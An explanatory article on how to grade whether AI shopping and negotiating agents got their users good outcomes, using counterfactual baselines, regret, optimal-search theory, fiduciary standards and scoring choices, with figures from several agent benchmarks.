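# Counterfactual baselines for grading whether an AI agent got its user a good outcome

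## Why a completed task does not show that the user was well served

A counterfactual baseline is an outcome that could have happened but did not, used to judge the actual outcome. Regulators already apply such baselines to people who act for others, such as stockbrokers. Since 2025, people have also asked how AI agents measure up to such baselines. These agents are programs built on language models that can search shops, compare products, message sellers and pay. Such an agent can follow every instruction and still leave its user worse off than necessary.

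That person is the user, called the "principal" in law and economics. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may be a seller, a buyer or another agent, and its interests differ from the user's. The grader is the person or program that scores what the agent achieved. A developer choosing between two versions of a shopping agent needs a grader, and so does anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent with a credit card. Grading is difficult because the score depends partly on a purchase that was never made.

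### A washing machine for $560

Suppose a user wants a washing machine of a given specification and will pay up to $700 for it. Four sellers would have sold it, at fixed prices of $480, $510, $560 and $640. The agent buys it for $560.

A completion check tests for a confirmed order of the right machine within the spending limit. This purchase passes, and the other three would have passed too, so the check cannot rank them. The user paid $80 more than necessary, since the same machine was on sale for $480, but may still be content because the price was $140 below the limit.

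Measuring that loss requires a value function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is for the user. A simple one is enough here. A machine that meets the specification is worth $700 minus its price, and no machine is worth zero. Real users also care about delivery dates, noise and how responsive the seller is, so their value functions need more terms. An option is feasible if it meets all the user's hard requirements. All four offers are feasible, but a smaller machine would not be, even at $430, and neither would the right machine at $720.

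The $700 is the user's reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept. Sellers also have reservation prices, which they normally keep private. The outside option is what the user has if the agent makes no deal, here the old machine or the launderette. At exactly $700, the user would be equally happy to buy or to keep the outside option. Surplus is the value a deal gives a party beyond having no deal, so the user's surplus at $560 is $140. Regret is the value of the baseline outcome minus the value of the outcome obtained. If the baseline is the cheapest feasible purchase, which would give the user a surplus of $220, regret is $220 − $140 = $80.

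| Outcome | User's surplus | Regret against the $480 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at $480 | $220 | $0 |
| Buy at $510 | $190 | $30 |
| Buy at $560 (what the agent did) | $140 | $80 |
| Buy at $640 | $60 | $160 |
| No purchase | $0 | $220 |

An oracle is a reference decision-maker that has information the agent lacks. In this example, it knows all four prices before choosing and buys at $480. To score the agent between 0 and 1, graders also need a ceiling, the outcome that scores 1, and a floor, the outcome that scores 0. The oracle's purchase is a natural ceiling. The floor is less obvious. It could be no purchase at all or the purchase of the $640 machine, and the agent's $560 purchase scores lower with the second floor than with the first.

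### What the transcript leaves out

Even a careful reading of the agent's work may not show whether the user was well served. Suppose the grader has the whole transcript, with every search, every page the agent opened and every message up to the order confirmation. The grader sees nothing that looks careless: the agent searched one marketplace, found the machine at $560 and $640, and bought the cheaper one.

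Suppose the sellers at $480 and $510 exist on sites the agent never visited. Regret is then $80. If those sellers did not exist, regret would be zero, but the transcript would be identical. No human or machine reader could tell the two cases apart from the transcript alone.

A transcript can sometimes prove that the agent missed a better offer. If the $480 offer appeared on the second page of results and the agent scrolled past it, the grader has good evidence of a shortfall, provided the machine was in stock and met the specification. To conclude that no better offer existed, the grader would need to know from another source that the agent saw every offer.

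Researchers who build simulated shops can avoid this problem because they create the catalogue as well as the customer. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) starts from the observation that a final shopping cart shows where an interaction ended but not how it got there. Its simulator therefore keeps the target cart, the state of the catalogue and a log of the agent's tool calls throughout each trial. One of the paper's analyses sorts the grader's questions by the record needed to answer them: the cart, the transcript, the state of the shop or the full simulator record.

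Outside a simulator, offers may be missing because somebody left them out. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, reports that Walmart decides which products Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks that list. A complete record of such a session would begin after Walmart had made the most important selection.

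A survey is a reasonable way to learn whether the machine fits the kitchen and whether the delivery was a nuisance, because the user knows these things best. But the user will probably compare $560 with $700, when the comparison that matters is with $480, a number the user has probably never seen. People can fail to notice that they got the worse of two deals.

### Regret as a subtraction

The idea of measuring a decision against the best available one comes from statistical decision theory. The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the formula in 1951, while explaining the work of Abraham Wald, and gave it a fuller treatment in a later book. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, uses "income" for what a person gets from an act when a particular state of the world holds. The "loss" is then the income the person could have had by acting with certain knowledge of that state,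 minus the income from the act actually chosen:

L(f; i) = max I(f′; i) − I(f; i)

Here f is the chosen act, i is the true state, and the maximum is over every act f′ the person could have chosen. In the washing machine example, i is the list of four prices, f is buying from the third seller, and the loss is the same $80.

Other writers had proposed calling this quantity "regret". Savage disliked the word, partly because it seemed emotionally charged and partly because it could mislead readers into thinking that the person necessarily finds out about the loss. The name stuck, but his second objection is a good one and applies directly to satisfaction surveys, which can miss the $80 loss if the user never hears of the $480 seller.

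Wald had used "loss" differently, to mean the negative of income, and an example in the book shows why the difference matters. Three coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and a person has to guess whether the odd one is a penny or a dime. If it is a penny, the person pays a tax of 10; if it is a dime, the person receives a bonus of 20. A wrong guess costs 8, and for a fee of 1 the person may look at one coin before guessing. The tax and the bonus greatly affect income but don't affect loss in the book's sense, because no decision can change them. Similarly, if all four sellers in the shop example had charged $50 more, the user's surplus from the third seller would have dropped from $140 to $90 but regret would still be $80, so a grader who looked only at surplus would mark the agent down for a rise in prices.

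The coins also show how demanding the standard is. The best plan is to pay the fee, look at a coin picked at random and guess that the odd coin is of the other denomination. This fails one time in three, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, and Savage proves that no other plan guarantees a smaller one. A person who already knew the coins would lose nothing, so even someone who plays as well as the rules allow shows a loss against the fully informed standard. By the same reasoning, $80 of regret against an oracle establishes that a better option existed, but not that the shopping agent made a mistake.

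### What human agents owe

Economists approached the problem from the perspective of the person who delegates. In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) uses Michael Jensen and William Meckling's definition, in which an agency problem arises whenever one person engages another to take discretionary actions that affect the first person's welfare and that the first person can only imperfectly observe. Agency costs are the losses that follow when their interests diverge.

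None of the obvious remedies is enough. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, and an agent with no discretion is not much use. Supervising the agent often requires the expertise the principal was trying to hire. Commission helps only in part. An estate agent on a 5% commission has no reason to put in $100 worth of extra effort to raise a sale price by $1,000, because the agent would receive only $50 of the gain.

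The remaining option is to judge the agent by results, which Sitkoff also considers imperfect. When an estate agent cannot find a buyer at the price the owner wants, the owner can seldom tell whether the agent was idle, the price was too high or the market was weak. The same problem arises when the agent succeeds, as in the washing machine purchase. The $560 price could result from a poor search in a market with cheaper offers or a thorough search in a market without them.

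Much of this theory concerns human agents who are tempted to favour themselves. An AI agent without this temptation can still cost its user $80 by searching only one site. The theory's account of observation applies whatever the agent's motive.

The law treats following instructions and serving the principal's benefit as separate duties. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law, an agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions. A different section says the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship. An agent that buys the right machine for under $700 has followed the instruction, but a completion check does not show whether the purchase also served the user's benefit.

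An agent owes a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty. Sitkoff describes the duty of care as an objective standard based on what a reasonable or prudent person would have done in like circumstances, or, where the agent has special skills, a prudent person with those skills. This standard is also counterfactual, but unlike regret, it compares the agent's conduct with that person's conduct. An agent who searched prudently and had bad luck has therefore met it, regardless of the $80.

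Stockbrokers have a duty closer to what a grader of shopping agents needs. *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". A firm that routes orders automatically and does not review each one must, at least every quarter, compare the executions it obtained with a counterfactual baseline, the executions it could have obtained from competing markets.

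The rule requires diligence, not perfect knowledge. FINRA judges diligence by factors that include how many markets the broker checked and how accessible the quotation was. If a customer, unprompted, directs an order to a particular market, the broker need not look for a better one. By the same logic, a user who told the agent to buy from the third seller would have no complaint about the $480 offer. Brokers have one large advantage over shopping agents: many securities have published quotes at a known time, while nobody publishes a consolidated quote for washing machines.

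These duties may not bind software, because the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, and a program is not a person. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of AI agents that schedule meetings and bargain for a user, holds that similar standards should ultimately apply to such agents.

### Agents that spend money

When programs only recommended products, users could look around before making the final choice themselves. That began to change in September 2025, when OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping*). A year later, Meta released Muse, which can browse, choose and check out for a shopper. Muse topped Apple's App Store that same month (CBS News, 2026, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*).

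Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). They have some grounds for caution. In Microsoft's tests of models up to GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since replaced, agents closed nearly every deal but often at poor prices. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a McGill University simulation in which eight models were more likely to miss the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and inspecting product details carried a cost.

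Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant altogether (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). By November, some retail sites accepted AI shopping agents and others blocked them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

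In the washing machine example, suppose the shop charging $480 blocks AI agents. The user could have bought the machine there in ten minutes, but the agent could not have bought it there at all. The user is still $80 worse off than someone who had shopped in person, yet a grader who counts that $80 against the agent is blaming it for not making a purchase it had no way to make.

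## Choosing which alternative to compare the outcome with

If the $480 shop blocks AI agents, the cheapest purchase the agent could have made was at $510. Measured against that purchase, regret falls from $80 to $50, even though the agent's behavior and the user's bill are the same. Several other baselines are also defensible, and they lead to quite different grades for the same washing machine purchase.

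### Reference points for a $560 purchase

| Baseline | Question it answers | Reference cost | The $560 purchase is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome in hindsight | What was the best deal anywhere? | $480 | $80 worse |
| Best reachable outcome | What was the best deal the agent's tools and access allowed? | $510 | $50 worse |
| Best decision at the time | What would a good searcher have expected to pay, knowing only what the agent could know? | $535 | $25 worse |
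| Simple rule | What would a shop picked at random have charged, on average? | $547.50 | $12.50 worse |
| Outside option | Was the deal better than no deal? | $700 | $140 better |

The $535 figure depends on what the agent knew about shops it had not yet visited and on what a visit costs. The other figures come directly from the four prices and the user's limit.

The best outcome in hindsight counts every price, including those the agent couldn't see. It measures the user's full loss without requiring a judgment about what the agent knew. But no searcher can meet this standard regularly, and it needs a cutoff date. If the $480 shop cuts its price to $430 the day after the purchase, for example, the evaluator has to decide whether the regret is now $130. The baseline is even harder to define when sellers respond to the agent, because a different opening message might have led to different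 prices.

Comparing the outcome only with those the agent could have reached is fairer to the agent, but a developer can exploit this by limiting the agent's access. If the developer connects it to a single marketplace with machines at $560 and $640, the best reachable price is $560, and an agent that pays it has zero regret even if another shop sells one for less. Graders should therefore exclude only the shops the agent couldn't access, not those it could have visited but didn't, and should check who restricted its access.

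A grader can also compare the agent's outcome with what a simple rule or another agent gets in the same market. Picking one of the four shops at random costs $547.50 on average, so the agent did slightly worse than chance. With the $480 shop closed, the random average rises to $570, and the agent did slightly better than chance. This method doesn't require knowing the best available deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a trial in which Anthropic reported that the same items sold for $3.64 more on average through its Opus model than through its Haiku model. However, graders can make the standard almost as strict or lenient as they like by choosing a better or worse rule.

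The outside option is the least demanding baseline, since every purchase below $700 beats it. It can still be used to detect a serious failure, such as an agent buying the machine for $720 and leaving the user $20 worse off than if it had bought nothing.

### When another search is worth its cost

Visiting shops takes time and sometimes money. If the baseline leaves these out, every unvisited shop counts as a missed opportunity, even though some were not worth visiting. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a searcher should stop looking.

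*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces closed boxes that each contain an unknown reward. She knows the odds for each box but must pay to open it. She can stop at any point and keep the best reward found so far, or a fallback reward if nothing beat it. One of the paper's applications is shopping for the lowest price, where the boxes are shops, the reward is what the good is worth minus its price, and the fallback is doing without the good, which is the user's outside option.

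For prices, it is easier to use the version in *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022), where the searcher wants the lowest cost. Each shop has a cutoff z, the price in hand at which the expected saving from checking that shop exactly equals the cost of checking it:

E[max(z − p, 0)] = c

Here p is the shop's unknown price, c is the cost of checking, and E is the average over the prices the shop might charge. Weitzman calls z the shop's reservation price, but it is unrelated to the user's $700 maximum.

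Suppose the next shop is equally likely to charge $480 or $640, and checking it costs $15. Only the $480 price would save anything, and it has a probability of one half, so:

0.5(z − 480) = 15, which gives z = $510

An agent holding an offer of $560 should therefore look again. Looking costs $15 and has a 50% chance of saving $80, so the expected total cost is $15 + 0.5 × $480 + 0.5 × $560 = $535, the figure in the table. An agent that stops at $560 costs its user $25 in expectation.

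An agent holding an offer of $505 should stop, because checking the shop costs $15 and the expected saving is only $12.50. Stopping was still the right decision if the shop later turns out to charge $480, even though the agent's regret in hindsight is $25. A correct decision to check can also look wrong in hindsight. The agent with the $560 offer may pay $15 to check the shop, find a price of $640 and end up $15 poorer.

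When several shops remain, the agent should visit the one with the lowest cutoff first and stop once the price in hand is below every remaining cutoff. Surprisingly, each cutoff depends on that shop alone. The best shop to visit first can therefore have a higher average price than the others. For example, a clearance shop might charge $400 one time in five and $690 otherwise, and also cost $15 to check. Its average price is $632, against $560 for the shop that charges $480 or $640, but its cutoff is $475, from 0.2(z − 400) = 15, so the agent should visit it first. An agent that starts with $560 in hand pays an average of $523, including search costs, if it visits the clearance shop first, and $526 if it visits it second.

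The agent can always walk away from a high price, so a shop's possible high prices don't affect when the agent should visit it. A small chance of a very low price matters a great deal, because it could end the search early. The best possible plan may therefore start with a shop that looks unpromising, and a grader may be wrong to criticise an agent for starting there.

The grader can get the $523 without simulating the whole search. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a shortcut that turns the problem into one where all the values are free to see. For prices, the grader raises any price below a shop's cutoff to the cutoff, then takes the lowest figure available. The clearance shop now counts as $475 or $690 and the other shop as $510 or $640. With the $560 offer still in hand, the lowest of the three averages $523.

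Cutoffs fall as searching gets cheaper. If checking the ordinary shop cost $1 instead of $15, its cutoff would be $482, and even an agent with a $505 offer should look. If checking were free, the agent should check every shop it can reach, and the best decision at the time would lead to the best reachable outcome. A person may reasonably value an afternoon of shopping at far more than $15, but software can often open another page in seconds, so the effort of searching is a weaker justification for stopping when the agent is an AI than when it is a human.

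Agents seem to search more extensively than people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found this pattern when comparing five language models with human field data over 7,000 sessions. In theory, this should help buyers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) shows in an economic model that consumers gain when technology makes search easier without changing how deeply they inspect each product.

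Search is unlikely to become free, however, because model calls cost money and users have to wait. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes possible markets in which shopping agents buy verified product information, and even reviewers' time, piece by piece. It proposes a stopping rule close to Weitzman's, in which the agent buys information until the next piece is worth less than its price or isn't worth bothering a human for.

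### Which odds the agent should have known

The calculation above depends on assumed odds. If the agent had had reason to believe that the next shop charged $480 only one time in ten, the cutoff would have been $630, and stopping at $560 would have been correct rather than a $25 mistake. Anyone who uses the best decision at the time as a baseline therefore has to say whose beliefs count and where they came from.

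In a simulated shop, the designer can take the odds from the distribution that generated the prices, and can tell the agent what that distribution is. In a real market, the grader might use past prices, provided the agent could have looked them up. Either way, the grader should fix the odds before seeing what the unvisited shop charged, because a grader who already knows about the $480 price will find it easy to believe the agent should have expected it.

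*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the box problem to a language model that generates several answers and keeps the best. If an adversary may choose any distribution of rewards, no single stopping policy can keep its shortfall against Weitzman's fully informed searcher within a fixed limit. But Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, proves that when a searcher learns about prices along the way, simple cutoffs remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

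Weitzman warns that the 1979 rule does not readily generalise, and two of the omissions he lists matter especially for software. The model allows only one search at a time, whereas an agent can open 20 shop pages at once. It also treats the boxes as independent, so the searcher learns nothing about the next shop's price from a high price at this one. In practice, three high quotes in a row may mean that the machine is in short supply everywhere.

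### Tool-Lab and the $10 inspection

Wadi and Ma also ran the McGill University test of whether models find the lowest unit price. In Tool-Lab, their simulated shop, a model has to request each piece of product information separately before it chooses, so the researchers can see what it looked at as well as what it bought. Nordqvist describes one experiment from their working paper, which they revised in October 2026. Eight models chose between coffee products. The researchers varied whether the goal named the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and whether each inspection carried a simulated $10 charge.

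| Share of sessions in which the models chose the lowest unit price | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and there was a charge for inspection, the models missed the lowest unit price in 71% of sessions, compared with 11% when inspection was free. They often skipped the cents or the package weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. Separating dollars from cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, though models could still leave out the weight.

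Whether this was an error depends on whether the $10 counts as the user's money. If it does, skipping the cents was right, because they change the price of one packet by at most 99 cents and no shopper should pay $10 to see them. The weight could matter more, but inspecting it would have to save over $10 to be worthwhile, which is a lot for one packet of coffee. By Weitzman's test, many of the 71% may have been sensible savings. The models with the specific goal may even have overspent, paying for $10 inspections to save a dollar or two.

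The effect of the wording complicates this defence. The charge and the money at stake were the same in both conditions, yet the models found the lowest unit price 83% of the time with the specific goal. They may have treated the specific goal as an order to find the lowest unit price whatever the search cost, and the vague goal as permission to economise, which would be reasonable. But they may also have reacted to the mention of a charge without weighing it against anything. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by varying the charge and the size of the order. A model that is economising should inspect more when the user wants 50 kilograms of coffee than when the user wants one packet.

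The correct benchmark for Tool-Lab would also differ from Weitzman's rule because a shopping agent can buy a packet without checking its weight, whereas Pandora has to open a box before taking its contents. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies searchers who may take one box unopened. Doing so saves the inspection cost but risks disappointment, and having this option can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best point to stop.

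### Whether language models stop at the right time

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a small open model, directly with an optimal stopping rule. They gave it 100 puzzles, each with three boxes, one of which held a prize worth 1. The model could check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplied the eventual prize by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The best policy is to check the likeliest remaining box until one box's probability of holding the prize exceeds the discount factor, then commit to that box.

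The model followed the best policy in 23% of puzzles without the odds for each box and in 94% with the odds in its prompt. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the best policy's 0.649. Much of the original failure therefore came from missing information, and a grader who took the 23% as a measure of poor judgment would be blaming the model for not using odds it didn't have. With the odds but without step-by-step reasoning, the model matched the policy only 20% of the time, so the information wasn't sufficient by itself.

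Ding and colleagues call their best policy an oracle, but it is given only the odds. An oracle with full hindsight would be given the prize's location, so it would commit at once and earn 1 every time. Compared with that oracle, their best policy would have an average regret of 0.351.

A second experiment by Ding and colleagues shows that discounting the reward for searching can change which version of a model ranks higher. The model answered factual questions and could look up information first, but doing so reduced its reward. With reasoning off, it looked something up for 97.7% of questions and got 61.9% right. With reasoning on and an estimate of its own chance of being right, it looked things up less often and got 51.2% right. A grader who counted correct answers would prefer the first version, but the second received a higher reward after the discounts, 0.293 against 0.244.

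Agents can also keep working long after they should have stopped. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes failed without warning and returned irrelevant text. The researchers recorded how some of the models judged the results. These models recognised the failing tool's results as useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped and answered on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right. Most of the seven were small open models, some dating from 2024. Only Claude Sonnet 5 showed some tendency to stop in response to the evidence without prompting.

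Putting a price on each search did not reliably help. The three smallest models still searched until their last permitted action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. This weakens the charitable reading of Tool-Lab, because a model that searches less after hearing about a charge may not have worked out that the search wasn't worth the money. A rule enforced by the software worked for every model. After five results that the agent itself judged useless, the software allowed it only to answer.

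Graders can also misjudge when an agent should stop searching. *Search Wisely* (2025) measures how often agents search too much by rerunning each search step without the search. If the answer stays the same, the search counts as unnecessary. This method relies on hindsight, so it would count some good decisions as mistakes. The agent that held a $560 offer was right to pay $15 to check the next shop. But half the time it would find a price of $640 and still buy at $560, and the check would count as unnecessary.

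### Matching the baseline to the purpose

For comparing models on the same tasks, the best outcome in hindsight works well as a baseline, as long as search costs are subtracted from each model's result. It is a strict standard, but equally strict for every model. An agent that pays $510 does $50 better than one that pays $560, whether the grader measures both from $480 or from $700. Problems arise when each model has its own baseline. Suppose two agents each pay $510, but the first could have used a shop charging $480, while $510 was the best price the second could reach. Measured against the best price each could reach, the first has $30 of regret and the second has none, although their users paid the same. A customer choosing between the two products therefore needs a common baseline, while a developer who wants to know which agent searches better with the access it has needs the baseline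 of what each could reach.

To decide whether an agent is to blame, its choice should be compared with the best decision it could have made at the time, among the options it could reach and its duties allowed. This is close to the legal duty of care, which also concerns conduct rather than luck. An agent that stops at $560 when it should have checked the next shop has made a mistake with an expected cost of $25, even if that shop turns out to charge $640 and hindsight regret is zero. If the agent had no access to the $480 shop, the responsibility lies with the shop that blocked it or the developer who chose its connections.

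Compensation should be based on what the user would have paid, at the actual prices, if the agent had made the right decision given the information available at the time. Suppose again that the agent wrongly stopped at $560. If the next shop was charging $480, a proper search would have cost the user $495 including the $15 check, so the user lost $65. If the shop was charging $640, a proper search would have cost $575, because the user would have bought the same machine for $560 and also paid for the check. The agent still made a mistake in that case, but there is no loss to compensate.

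None of these baselines shows whether users should delegate the purchase at all. That depends on how the agent's outcome compares with what they would have managed alone, after allowing for the value of their own time. An agent that cannot buy from the $480 shop can do worse than the user would have alone, even if it searches perfectly and owes nothing.

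## Turning the shortfall into a score

After choosing a baseline, a grader must decide how to measure the gap between that baseline and the agent's result. The $560 washing machine cost $80 more than the cheapest one, was the third cheapest of four, and gave the user 64% of the available surplus. All three measurements are correct, but they could lead to different grades. When a grader averages scores over many tasks, different measures can rank two agents in opposite orders.

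In the table below, the ceiling is the $480 purchase and the floor is no purchase. The user's surplus is v for the actual outcome, v* for the ceiling and v₀ for the floor.

| Score | Formula | The $560 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | v* − v | $220 − $140 = $80 |
| Share of available surplus | (v − v₀) / (v* − v₀) | 140/220 = 0.64 |
| Ratio to the oracle | v / v* | 140/220 = 0.64 |
| Rank among feasible options | 1 + number of better options | Third of four |
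| Pass within a tolerance t | v* − v ≤ t | Fails at t = $50, passes at t = $100 |
| Cumulative regret | Sum of v* − v over all decisions | $80 so far |
| Worst-case regret | Largest v* − v over all possible conditions | Needs more than one possible market |

### Scoring one purchase

Regret in dollars is the easiest score to explain to the person who paid, and dollar amounts add up across purchases. But an $80 loss is more serious on a washing machine than on a car, and regret can't be measured in dollars if the value function is a preference score for meeting times.

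Dividing by the amount at stake solves this problem, because the resulting share of available surplus is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling, whatever the units. The ratio to the oracle gives the same figure here only because the floor is worth zero, and it stops making sense if even the oracle would lose money. Taking the ratio of the two prices instead would give 480/560 = 0.86, a higher score for the same purchase, because the unavoidable $480 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

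Ranking the options requires only an order of preference, not dollar values. Some travel-planning tests similarly accept any choice in the top 5% or 10%. But a rank doesn't show how far apart the options are, and irrelevant listings can change it. If ten more sellers offered the machine at $650, the purchase would rank third of 14 instead of third of four, even though the user would have paid the same price.

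A pass/fail grade discards even more information. Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench counts an outcome as good if the agent captures at least half of the available value. The same cutoff here would be $590, so a purchase at $591 would count as poor, while purchases at $589 and $480 would both count as good.

### Adding up regret over many decisions

An agent that places a similar order every month makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, so it is natural to add up its regrets. Online learning, the study of decisions made in sequence with feedback along the way, supplies the usual formulas. In its standard problem, the multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards are unknown. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concentrates on a quantity called pseudo-regret:

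nμ* − E[μ(I₁) + … + μ(Iₙ)]

Here n is the number of decisions, μ* is the average reward of the best option, μ(Iₜ) is the average reward of the option picked at decision t, and E is the average over everything the player might pick. The baseline is the option with the highest average reward, whereas plain regret uses the option that turned out best on the rewards actually drawn.

The difference matters even in a simple market. Suppose two shops each charge either $480 or $560 every month, decided by separate tosses of a fair coin, and the agent must pick a shop each month before seeing either price. Both shops average $520, so pseudo-regret is zero whatever the agent does. Over four months, though, one shop will usually be cheaper than the other. On average, the agent will have $43.75 of regret against whichever shop was cheaper overall, and $80 against a buyer who picks the cheaper shop every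 month.

All of that regret is bad luck. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), random fluctuations in the totals can be as large as the square root of the number of decisions. So no learning rule can guarantee expected regret that grows more slowly than that, whereas good rules keep pseudo-regret to logarithmic growth. To see whether an agent is learning which shop is better, a grader should check whether its pseudo-regret per decision falls over time.

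The same approach works for the steps within one task. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), agents choose which records to read before travelling, and reading the wrong one can lock a change they need to make. A solver calculates the best possible chance of success at each point. The score for a step is how much the agent's choice lowers that chance, and the solver adds up these losses over the task. In the search example, stopping too early at $560 would add a loss of $25.

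### Preparing for the worst case

Calculating worst-case regret requires a list of what might happen, but not how likely each possibility is. Savage proposed choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret.

The agent that holds the $560 offer can pay $15 to check a shop that charges either $480 or $640. If it stops, its maximum regret is the $65 it loses when the price is $480. If it checks, its maximum regret is the $15 fee. Under minimax regret, the agent should therefore check. This holds even if the chance of the $480 price is only one in ten, although checking would then raise the expected cost from $560 to $567. The rule suits markets where nobody knows the odds, but works poorly when the odds are well known.

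Savage preferred minimax regret to applying minimax directly to income, because someone following the income rule might ignore even extensive information. But Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports that Parmigiani later suggested minimax regret has the same flaw. Graders therefore shouldn't assume that the agent with the lowest worst-case regret makes good use of the information it can look up.

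Worst-case regret also depends on which alternatives are in the comparison. Suppose one agent saves its users $100 in an ordinary week and $50 in a sale week, while a second saves $40 and $90. The largest regret is $40 for the first agent and $60 for the second, so the first looks safer. Now add a third agent that saves nothing in an ordinary week and $150 in a sale week. The first agent's largest regret rises to $100 while the second's stays at $60, so the second now looks safer, even though neither agent's savings have changed.

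Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it is also unclear whether the comparison should include opportunities already given up. If the $480 machine sells out while the agent reads reviews, the grader has to decide whether to keep it in the comparison.

### A $300 offer nobody could find

Suppose a fifth seller had the washing machine for $300, on a site that no search could have found. The ceiling on surplus rises to $400, and the agent's share falls from 140/220 = 0.64 to 140/400 = 0.35, although the agent did nothing differently. Its regret also rises, from $80 to $260. The $50 gap between this agent and one that paid $510 stays the same, but the difference between their shares shrinks from about 0.23 to 0.13.

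The share also depends on the floor, which here is set by the user's stated limit. If the user had given a limit of $1,000 instead of $700, the share would be 440/520 = 0.85. With a limit of $570, it would be 10/90 = 0.11. Regret is $80 in both cases. An agent whose users overstate their limits will therefore appear to capture more of the surplus.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, had 18 models run simulated online stores for a year and bargain with suppliers. On their scale, paying the public reference price scores 0 and paying the lowest price the supplier could accept scores 1. Accepting the opening quote scores 0.50. The models' average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. If accepting the opening quote scored 0 instead, that range would be roughly 0.19 to 0.62.

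An agent's own behavior can change the ceiling, which is the most an oracle could have earned. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), models played a merchant against three automated rivals that lowered their prices after losing a customer. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking off, earned $2,769 and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned $2,614. But Gemini won more customers, and its rivals' lower prices reduced its ceiling to about $8,400, compared with $9,400 for Opus. Gemini therefore earned a larger share of its ceiling, 0.310 against 0.295. When the researchers recalculated the ceiling with the same competing offers for every model, Opus led by 0.293 to 0.276.

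### Average share against total money

Two agents each complete two tasks. Task A has $220 at stake and task B has $10.

| | Task A | Task B | Mean share | Total regret | Share of all $230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | Loses $110 (share 0.50) | Loses $0 (share 1.00) | 0.75 | $110 | 0.52 |
| Agent Y | Loses $22 (share 0.90) | Loses $8 (share 0.20) | 0.55 | $30 | 0.87 |

X has the higher mean share, but Y costs its user $80 less. The mean share gives both tasks equal weight, so saving $8 on task B makes up for losing $88 on task A. The last column avoids this by adding up the money before dividing.

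If one person or company pays for everything, the total is what matters. Weighting tasks equally is reasonable if the amounts are arbitrary, as when a benchmark designer made up the prices and wants to know how well an agent handles a typical task. It may also be fairer when the tasks belong to different users, since $8 can matter more to one person than $80 does to another.

Fan and colleagues found a larger reversal when they calculated profit per tool call. GPT-5.5 ranks fourth of 18 if the grader divides average profit by average calls, but 17th if the grader calculates the ratio for each run and then averages the five. It went bankrupt on day 17 in two of those runs, after only 200 and 225 calls, so its loss per call in them was very large.

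The models' ranking on fraud also depended on whether it was measured by share of budget or by total spending. Qwen3.5-Plus spent the largest share of its budget with fraudulent suppliers, about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was about 18%, but it bought so much more that it paid them 50 times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus did.

### When there is no deal

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a failed negotiation a surplus of zero, because the user still has the outside option. Leaving failures out of the average would reward an agent for giving up on difficult negotiations. Suppose an agent captures 95% of the surplus on one purchase and abandons nine others that were equally possible. Its average is 0.95 if the grader counts only completed deals and 0.095 if the abandoned ones count as zeros.

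The two averages are linked by an exact formula:

average share over all possible deals = proportion of deals closed × average share in closed deals

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three quantities for models bargaining over prices with simulated counterparties. GLM-5.1 captured more than Claude Opus 4.6 in the deals each model closed, 0.721 against 0.699. But GLM-5.1 closed 95.1% of the possible deals and Opus closed 99.3%, so Opus scored higher overall, 0.694 to 0.686.

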